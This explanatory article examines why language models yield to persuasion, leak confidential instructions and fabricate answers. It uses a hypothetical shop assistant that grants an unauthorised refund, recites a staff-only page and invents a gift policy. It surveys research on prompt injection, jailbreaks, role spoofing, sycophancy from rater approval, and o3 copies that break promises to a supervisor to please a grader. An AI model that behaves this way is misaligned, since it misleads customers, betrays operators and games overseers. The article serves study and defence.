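# Why language models are gullible: persuasion, leaked secrets, fabricated answers and the guardrails against them

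## What it means to call a language model gullible

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT is a product built around one or more language models. Engineers who work with these models often call them gullible. Roughly, they mean that a model goes along with what people tell it or ask of it when it has good reason not to. The word describes behaviour and leaves open what state of mind, if any, lies behind it. Engineers use it when assistants let users talk them into things they should refuse, reveal information that their operators told them to keep secret, or make up answers.

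### One shop, three failures

Suppose a kitchenware shop puts a support assistant on its website and has it answer from the shop's policy manual. The manual allows customers a refund within 30 days of purchase, without exceptions. It also has a page for staff, which the shop has told the assistant not to share. That page allows a £15 credit for anyone who complains twice about the same order.

A customer writes in about a kettle they bought 47 days ago. The assistant replies, correctly, that the time for a refund has passed. The customer objects that this is unfair, that they have shopped there for ten years, and that any decent business would make an exception. None of this bears on the rule, but the assistant apologises, says the customer has a fair point, and promises a refund.

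The customer then asks, out of curiosity, how the shop handles complaints. The assistant recites the staff page, £15 and all.

Finally, the customer asks whether a cousin in Norway can return a toaster sent as a gift. The manual doesn't cover gifts sent abroad, but the assistant invents a policy, replying that the shop accepts returns of international gifts for 60 days and supplies a prepaid label.

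In the kettle example, the assistant gave the right answer and then dropped it under pressure, which is called *yielding*. This was a failure because the customer offered only weak reasons. If they had sent a receipt showing that they bought the kettle 17 days ago, the same change of answer would have been correct. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) draws on earlier research that applies a similar standard to people and finds that they are not gullible, because strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. The kettle customer's weak arguments changed the assistant's answer as effectively as a receipt would have.

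The staff page, by contrast, is a case of *disclosure*. The reply was entirely true, and the customer got it just by asking, without any pressure. The only fault was that it went to someone who should not have received it.

The assistant lacked the information to answer the customer's question about the toaster. Nobody had pushed it, and it had no secret to guard. The right reply was *abstention*, which means declining to answer or telling the customer that the manual does not cover the case. Instead, the assistant gave a *fabrication*, a plausible statement that is false or that the sources do not support. Most of the literature calls this a hallucination.

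A shop would have trouble catching all this with a single check. A check for truth would pass the staff page. So would a check for *groundedness*, the degree to which the documents an assistant has looked up support every claim in its answer, because those documents fully support the reply about the £15 credit. A check for secrets would pass the 60-day gift policy, because the policy is made up and reveals nothing secret.

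Still, these failures can overlap. If the customer had insisted that a gift policy existed, and the assistant had agreed and made up the details, the fabrication would have come from yielding to the customer. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with or flatters a user even though doing so makes its answer less accurate. The term would fit that case and the kettle. *Over-compliance* is a broader term for satisfying a request even when that means sacrificing truth, safety or confidentiality. The whole conversation could be classed as over-compliance, since the customer wanted a refund, some gossip and an answer, and got all three.

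### What is inside such an assistant

The model at the centre reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This is next-token prediction, and it makes the probability of a whole reply a product of many small steps:

P(reply | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | context, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

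The t's are the tokens of the reply, and the *context* is all the text the model reads before it replies. No term in the product stands for truth or distinguishes a rule from a plea. If a model treats true statements differently from false ones, or rules differently from pleas, the difference must come from the probabilities, which are learned in training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training in order. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in its network whenever the model makes a mistake. After weeks or months, this produces a base model with broad general information. *Post-training* then prepares the model for use. One method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people judge the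 model's outputs and the algorithm rewards the kinds they prefer. For tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers can reward correct answers directly.

The shop in the example did none of this. Like a company that builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model, it controls only what surrounds the model. It writes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before the customer's message and that the customer usually cannot see. It also supplies the manual and the software that searches it for passages relevant to each question and places them in the context. This makes the chatbot a *retrieval-based assistant*, and the technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The shop can also add *guardrails*, which are checks or restrictions on what goes into the model, what it can access, or what comes out. For example,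 a guardrail might hold back any promise of a refund until the till record confirms the date. When a guardrail wrongly blocks a harmless question or a sound answer, engineers call the mistake a *false positive*.

A language model receives the system prompt, the manual pages and the customer's pleas as a single sequence of tokens, so the companies that build models train them to weigh text by its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly ranks these sources. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer (here the shop), then those from the user (the customer). The shop's system prompt counts as a "developer" message in this ranking, because "system" messages come from OpenAI. Quoted text, search results and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction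 gives them some, as the shop's does when it tells the assistant to follow the manual.

By this standard, the assistant failed in the kettle exchange because the customer's plea ranks below the shop's rule. Even a half-promise earlier in the conversation would not have bound the assistant. The staff page is a failure for the same reason. The toaster case is harder to classify because no instruction from the customer conflicted with one from the shop. The *Model Spec* covers that kind of error separately, under mistakes of execution, and lists expressing uncertainty as one remedy. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully match it.

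OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants its models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. A model built this way has to follow instructions from the right party, but problems arise when it also obeys everyone else.

### How the word came into use

By March 2023, developers were calling models gullible for accepting obviously false statements from users. The word then gained a second use in computer security, largely through Simon Willison, the software developer who had coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022.

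*Prompt injection* is text, in a message or a document, that a model wrongly treats as an instruction with authority. For example, somebody could plant an order to grant refunds in a product review, and a shop's assistant could retrieve the review and obey it. The customer in the conversation might not know. A *jailbreak* is a user's own attempt to make a model produce something that its developer trained it to refuse or its operator told it to refuse. The plea about the kettle is a very mild jailbreak. Willison told RedMonk, an analyst firm, that prompt injection affects the applications people build on language models and not the models directly. In August 2026 Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that he had wrongly classified an attack as prompt injection, because the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website.

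*Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, October 2023) links prompt injection to gullibility. The article describes how GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, followed instructions written into pictures. Willison argued that a model has only its training data and whatever people feed it to go on, so it follows malicious instructions however they arrive. He added that "we need them to stay gullible", because models are useful to the extent that they follow instructions.

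Two months later, he no longer treated this as only a security matter. In *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, he described "a wider problem of gullibility", in which models "believe" (his quotation marks) what is in their training data, and then what is in the prompt. He compared them to a human personal assistant who believed everything anyone told them, and who would not be much help for long. In February 2024, the software engineer Steve Newman also applied the word to language models.

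In May 2024, with no attacker involved, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, repeated claims from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and jokes from the forum Reddit. Willison, in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, called gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs" (large language models). His *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* gave another example, in which Google Search described *Encanto 2*, a film that does not exist, after summarising an imaginary listing on a fan-fiction wiki. By then he was treating prompt injection as a consequence of gullibility, though a year earlier it had been his main evidence for it.

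These search errors don't exactly match any of the shop's failures. A summary that accurately reports what *The Onion* printed is well grounded but false. The closest match is yielding, with a document in place of the insistent customer. In both the search errors and the planted instructions, the software treated text from a poor source as if it came from a good one, and the word "gullible" fits this mistake best.

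In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan (2026) use the term more broadly. Their essay begins with a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. They argue that a human worker would refuse because instinct, social norms and job training give the worker a sense of what belongs in the situation, and because people stop and reconsider when something feels off. They conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people". They count as gullibility a tendency to answer where a worker would admit ignorance and ask the boss, a tendency to please, and a poor grasp of context. They also use "prompt injection" broadly enough to cover what most specialists would call jailbreaks.

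The comparison with people needs some care, because people can be gullible too. Schneier and Raghavan recall a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. Models also seem to be getting harder to fool. In June 2026 Willison reported on a public challenge in which some 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, by email, to get a secret out of an AI assistant, and nobody succeeded. He took this as a sign that the laboratories' training against prompt injection was working, though he still would not deploy a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage. Gullibility also held back AI agents, models that use tools in a loop to reach a goal, less than he had predicted. At the end of 2025 he judged that prediction "half right".

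"Gullible" fits the toaster case worst, because nobody told the assistant that the shop took back international gifts for 60 days. The assistant invented that answer, and a person who does so is more likely to be called a bluffer than gullible. At a stretch, one could say the assistant was gullible in going along with the question, which seemed to presuppose that some policy existed.

### Why "to seem knowledgeable" is not yet a motive

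"Bluffer" is also a difficult term, because it implies a purpose. People often say that a model gave a reply like the one about the toaster to seem knowledgeable. The reply does read that way, since it is fluent and specific, with a number of days and a prepaid label, but it is not by itself evidence of an aim. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do", in a remark that Willison (2023) reposted. Next-token prediction produced both the correct sentence about 30-day refunds and the false one about gifts, and the false one is called a hallucination only after somebody checks it.

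Researchers can put an aim into a model's context. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) includes a bank of instructions that describe bad traits for a model to display. One, under "hallucinating", calls for detailed and specific answers even if the model has to invent facts "to appear knowledgeable". Another, under "sycophantic", makes pleasing the user the primary goal. When a model fabricates under such an instruction, an observer can point to the text that states the purpose. The shop wrote no such instruction, yet its assistant might give the same reply word for word, so the reply alone cannot show whether something inside the model has the same effect as the instruction. Training that rewards answers people like could conceivably leave behind a disposition that qualifies as an aim, but to show this, researchers would need to vary what the model stands to gain and see its behaviour change,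 or take measurements inside the network.

Some researchers choose their terms carefully. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracks changes in what models assert under persuasion, and the word "stated" limits the claim to what an observer can record. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, uses "persuadability", which does not imply that every change of answer is a mistake. A tool that helps decide cases should be swayed by the better argument. The same study cites earlier work in which larger models, and models that reason step by step before answering, were harder to persuade.

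### One weakness or three

The assistant gave the customer what they wanted in each exchange, which is a reason to see a single weakness. But it had different information each time. It had a rule about the kettle and abandoned it, it had the staff page and reported it accurately, and it had no information about the toaster. Schneier and Raghavan use one word for most of these problems but separate them when discussing remedies. They think that overconfidence and eagerness to please result from choices developers make in training, while resistance to prompt injection will require fundamental advances in the science.

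The two views lead to different predictions that experiments can test. If over-compliance is one underlying trait, then models that yield easily should also leak and fabricate easily, training aimed at one failure should also reduce the others, and measurements inside the network should find some of the same machinery behind all of them. If the failures are separate, a developer could produce a model that no customer can argue into a refund but that still invents gift policies. Both views could also be partly right, since the failures may share one cause and each have others of their own. A better model might be enough to protect the shop from a single weakness, but if there are three, the shop would need to test and guard against each separately, and a good result on refunds would be little evidence of how the model would handle the toaster.

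## Explanations from how models are built and trained

If models give in to persuasion, leak secrets and fabricate answers for the same reason, that reason should lie in how developers build or train them. Engineers, security specialists and social scientists have proposed at least five causes. Most of these proposals try to explain why models give way to people or obey planted text, so they explain other failures less well. They also differ on how much a developer could change.

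### One channel for orders and everything else

In the 1960s, American telephone switches took commands over the same line that carried voices. A plastic whistle from a cereal box could produce one of the command tones, which let callers phone for free. Schneier recalls in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) that AT&T could change individual tones but could not stop this kind of fraud until a new system sent commands on a separate channel. He argues that language models have the same flaw. Because a model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, nothing guarantees that a shop's chatbot will follow the shop's rules over a customer's message.

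Databases had a similar problem, known as SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because there is no difference between data and instructions inside a model, which only predicts the next token.

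The same text can also be data in one conversation and an instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes an assistant whose operator forbids it to share project details with outsiders. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. The question is something to report if the user wants a summary of new emails, but if the user wants the assistant to answer them, it becomes a request that conflicts with the operator's rule.

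Before a model can apply any ranking of sources, it has to identify where each piece of text comes from. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this, using the markers around a message or using its style and meaning. Text that fakes both generally fools models, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that style outweighs the markers when the two conflict. The one-channel account predicts errors like these, and predicts that training will make them rarer without eliminating them. It also predicts that a planted order can work without containing an argument. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that researchers can analyse prompt injection, jailbreaks and the extraction of system prompts as the same failure, in which a model acts against a higher-ranking instruction, and this would cover both the staff page and kettle examples.

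However, a shared channel explains how a model could confuse the customer's authority with the shop's, but not why the model would favor the customer. People also hear orders, gossip and lies through the same ears. And models can often tell from the text which instruction ranks higher. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B-IT, a Google model, to answer only in English, and later asked it for French. With one unrelated exchange in between, it kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. Yet the same model was almost always right when they asked it to check for a conflict between the instructions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the fault as giving too much weight to the user's request, but this doesn't explain where the extra weight comes from either.

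### Thin context

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan describe three layers of context that people weigh: what they see and hear, who is asking, and what is appropriate to the role. A shop worker can see that a customer is angry, know that the customer has shopped there for ten years, and still decide that the refund rule matters more. Models, they argue, flatten these layers "into text similarity". A chatbot will say that a fast-food worker should not hand over the takings, but it cannot tell whether it is running a real restaurant or answering a hypothetical question. Models also lack an "interruption reflex", the habit of stopping when something feels off. The essay repeats a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, a request that a human worker would have laughed at.

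On this account, failures should cluster in unusual situations, which training for the average case covers badly, and making the model take a second look should help. Kariyappa and Suh had models either check incoming messages for conflicts or review their own drafts and rewrite them if necessary. Across three models, the better of the two methods cut violations on rule-following tasks by 81–99%. For GPT-5.3, the reduction fell to 45% when attackers adapted to the defence.

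These results support the idea of a missing pause better than flattening, because a model that had lost all trace of rank could not have found the violations. But a pause isn't always enough. In one test, a model wrote in its reasoning that a secret code must not appear in the reply, and then included the code in the reply.

More context does not reliably improve judgement either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question designed to invite undue agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models did take account of who was asking. The thin-context account is harder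 to test because it includes no way to measure flattening.

### Unfamiliar tricks or familiar manners

Newman guessed that crude ploys work on models because their training text rarely shows anyone rejecting such ploys. This is plausible, since people rarely write about a cashier refusing to empty the till for a stranger. If he is right, a ploy should stop working once a model has been trained on enough refusals of it, but a new one should still work.

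He also pointed out that an attacker can retry without cost. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting through. A model could therefore look much more gullible than a shop worker simply because an attacker can't try 300 times on the shop worker. This part of Newman's guess doesn't depend on how models are trained. The same formula shows how strong some recent defences are. In the public challenge that Willison reported, about 6,000 attempts failed. If each had had a 1-in-2,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of all of them failing would have been about 5%.

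Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, make nearly the opposite guess about training text. They found that standard persuasion tactics, such as appeals to authority, raised three models' compliance with requests for regulated drug syntheses from 35.3% to 51.3%. They suggest that the models learned this response from the many texts in which people defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments, and that human raters then reinforced it by rewarding polite and cooperative replies. If so, tactics that often work on people in the training text should work best on models.

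Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works. Their experiment varied the tactics but not the training, so it cannot show whether the models' tendency to yield came from human text, from the raters or from something else. The models had evidently learned something about manipulation, because they sometimes identified the tactic in their reasoning. One described the user as trying "to butter me up".

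The two guesses could both be true of the same ploy. What a model learns about a ploy could depend on how often people in its training text give in to it compared with how often they refuse. Newman stresses that refusals are rare, and Meincke and colleagues stress that giving in is common. The guesses conflict over a ploy that the text hardly mentions, which should work well if Newman is right and poorly if Meincke and colleagues are.

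An experiment could test this by adapting an existing method. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a model on matched sets of invented documents that implied opposite facts, then compared how the copies behaved. To study ploys, researchers could invent a social custom, such as a favour owed to anyone who carries a certain guild card. They would train one copy on stories in which people grant the favour, another on stories in which people refuse it, and a control copy on unrelated text. They would then give every copy the same harmless request, which its operator had told it to decline, with and without a mention of the card.

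If the card swayed the control copy and the refusal stories removed the effect, that would support Newman. If the card had little effect on the control copy but a large one on the copy given stories about favours, that would support Meincke and colleagues. The stories would have to be about people, because a model given stories about AI assistants granting favours might imitate them. Running the experiment on both a base model and a finished one would help show how much the raters contribute to the effect.

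### Training on approval

Sycophancy has a more precise explanation, which begins with the people who rate a model's replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through the mathematics. Suppose a customer wrongly says that the shop gives refunds for 60 days. Raters compare two replies, one that agrees and one that corrects the mistake. Developers then train a *reward model*, a program that scores replies, to predict the raters' choices. In the usual version, if A and B are the replies and r is the score of each:

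P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters pick the agreeing reply 73% of the time, it ends up with a score about 1 point higher. The developers next train the language model to produce replies that score well, without letting it move too far from where it started. In the ideal case, this changes the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

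Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the model originally agreed with the customer 20% of the time, a 1-point scoring advantage for agreeing would raise that to about 40% with β = 1 and 65% with β = 2. This can happen even if the raters don't value flattery itself, because they may find the agreeing reply kinder or share the customer's mistake.

The same process can also reduce sycophancy, since a reward model that scores corrections higher will lead the language model to correct users more often. Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, sycophancy may not increase, because a few strong preferences for corrections can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies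 to each question, and agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they repeatedly sampled several replies and kept the one with the top score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. The explanation therefore predicts that sycophancy will increase on some questions and decrease on others, depending on which replies the raters preferred.

The best-known evidence about the ratings comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, then used the labels to predict which reply people had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, but no single feature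 changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. It scored a convincing sycophantic reply higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

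Later work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta weakens the simple explanation that models learn flattery from people who prefer it. They separated cases where the user deserved agreement from cases where the user was wrong. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, but much of that difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the overall difference was only 1.5 points. Preferences also varied widely by topic. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

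Language models that developers use as judges can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the rules rewarded validation, although the researchers had not mentioned sycophancy in their request. They then trained a small Llama model with 20 sets of rules that promoted such values and 20 that promoted their opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first group and 36.9% with the second. The gap is modest, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

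A model could go further and learn to pursue the judge's approval as a goal in itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach copies of each version that the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Other copies learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

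This is better evidence of something like an aim than a fluent reply about toasters, but the aim was to satisfy an automated grader rather than a customer. In related tests of coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its tendency to side with users over OpenAI's leadership changed much less. A shop assistant with this disposition might grant the refund if it inferred that its grader rewarded pleasing customers, and refuse if it inferred that the grader rewarded enforcing the rules.

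### What developers can change

Developers choose their raters, their grading rules and how strongly they train for high scores, so they should be able to correct sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false claim. They have proved that a penalty of the right size would stop this stage of training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. The method needs a reliable detector of undue agreement, and they have not tested it in full training. Reward-seeking may be harder to remove, because aiming for a good score and aiming to do the job well can produce identical behavior during grading.

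Schneier and Raghavan consider the lack of an interruption reflex an engineering deficiency that developers could fix. But they say they do not know whether a model that reads trusted and untrusted text through the same channel can ever be immune to prompt injection.

The shared channel may be partly avoidable, however. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the network that marks documents as different from instructions. Models turn each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of tokens in documents, so the same word enters the network in a different form when it appears in a document than when it appears in an instruction. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating its pretraining, and it improved the separation of instructions from data even without special safety training.

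That could help the shop if somebody planted an instruction in a product review. It would help less in the kettle case, because the customer is entitled to give the assistant some instructions and the model still has to judge which ones. It would not help in the toaster case, where the assistant wasn't following a planted instruction and the statistics of guessing are the likelier explanation.

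## The mathematics of fabricated answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of why models guess. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

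Their argument has two parts. Pretraining leads a base model to produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Later training could remove them, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Both parts hold even if no customer insists on an answer and the model has no desire to seem knowledgeable. In April 2026 *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), with a new experiment and a more specific remedy.

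### Writing is harder than judging

Pretraining aims to produce a good model of language. A model that answered every question with "I don't know", or only recited true documents, would avoid falsehoods but would not meet that aim. To show that a good language model will still make errors, Kalai and colleagues compared writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid.

Take a large set of plausible statements, some valid and the rest false. An examiner sets a test in which half the items come from error-free training text and half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The examiner counts a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

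err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes a false statement, and err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid (iiv) test that it gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are far more false statements than valid ones. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the kind of text it was trained on.

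The proof considers both mistakes a model can make on the test, which are accepting a false statement and rejecting a valid one. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts it only if its probability is above 1/|E|, so the model writes each false statement it accepts at least twice as often as it comes up in the test. Valid statements make up half the test, so doubling the rate of wrong rejections gives the share of real text that falls below the threshold. A calibrated model writes below-threshold statements about as often as real text contains them. Few of those can be valid, since there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false.

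The bound can be very tight, as an example with one birthday shows. Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are false, so the threshold is 1/364 and the model rejects every date. This is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the valid half, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is very close to the actual error rate of 364/365 for a model that picks dates at random.

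The theorem holds for any model that fits a distribution of text, whatever its architecture and whether or not it works token by token. Researchers can also use it to trace false statements to the known causes of bad classification. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns that make errors easy to recognise. Counting letters is harder for a model that reads tokens. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found one. Better reasoning would not help with birthdays, because no pattern connects a person to a date.

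### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate depends on how many of them appear exactly once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala had proved an early form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't cover questions or the option of saying "I don't know". The 2025 version covers both. With a probability of at least 99%:

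err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question c. The formula uses the smallest |E_c|, which is 364 for birthdays.

Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. A calibrated base model should then give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. With 100 million examples, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, leaving a lower bound of 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone would subtract 90 points, and the bound would be useless because it would fall below zero.

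The model may well have memorised the facts it saw, and its errors come from the ones it never saw. But the facts it saw only once can be used to estimate how common the unseen ones are, by a method due to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 are the only specimens of their species, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if the text mentions many birthdays only once, there are probably many more that it doesn't mention at all.

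The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that comes close to this minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as people write it in the training text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the 20% case, with 100 million examples, it would be wrong at most about 20.1% of the time. This model shows why adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't fully solve the problem. A calibrated model copies how often people admit ignorance, but the questions on which they admit it aren't exactly the ones the model can't answer.

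The 20% figure assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If they ask more often about obscure people, the rate will be higher. The result also doesn't explain a notorious kind of fabrication, invented references to books and articles. Publications are usually mentioned several times, on authors' web pages and in other people's bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors may occur because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. If so, the singleton rate can't predict fabrication in general.

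### Calibration, and the model that stays silent

Both bounds subtract δ, so they constrain only a model that is reasonably well calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them. The theorem requires much less than this, because it compares the model with the text at a single threshold. Pretraining should make δ small, since otherwise the developers could improve the model's predictions just by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

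A model that always answers "I don't know" shows what happens when δ is large. If that reply counts as valid in the birthday example, the model never writes anything false. It still fails half the validity test because it rejects the true date, so the first term of the bound is still 1. But if people in the training text always give a date, the model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs there, so δ is also 1 and the bound falls below zero. Fabrication is therefore unavoidable for a calibrated base model, but not for a finished assistant. Vempala said in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training could in principle reduce the rate to zero.

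Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film records at a time and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which is how the false records could stay below the once-seen share without breaking the bound. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.)

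Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated larger models by repeating some training examples. For T5-Small, a small transformer, repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. With two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them. The effect also depended on the share of facts that appeared only once, so the experiments mainly confirm that calibration matters and don't offer a ready-made fix.

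Deployed assistants have been through post-training, so a bound for calibrated models may not apply to them. *Innovation* (2026) offers a bound without a calibration term, based on how much of a model's output goes beyond its training data. If only a few of the statements missing from that data are true, and the model has no information about which, most of what it adds will be false. The toaster case is similar, because the assistant had many possible policies to choose from and no information about any of them.

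### Why guessing survives later training

If post-training could teach models to abstain, why hasn't it done so completely? Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student whose best guess has a probability p of being right expects p points from guessing and none from leaving a blank, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

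Accuracy scores can make a worse assistant look better. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks abstaining above giving a wrong answer, but an accuracy score treats them as equal.

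The remedy is to take points off for errors. Choose a confidence threshold t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, for example, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the *Nature* version has the right figure.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from guessing, so it should abstain. The same model should answer under a milder rule:

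| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a guess with p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

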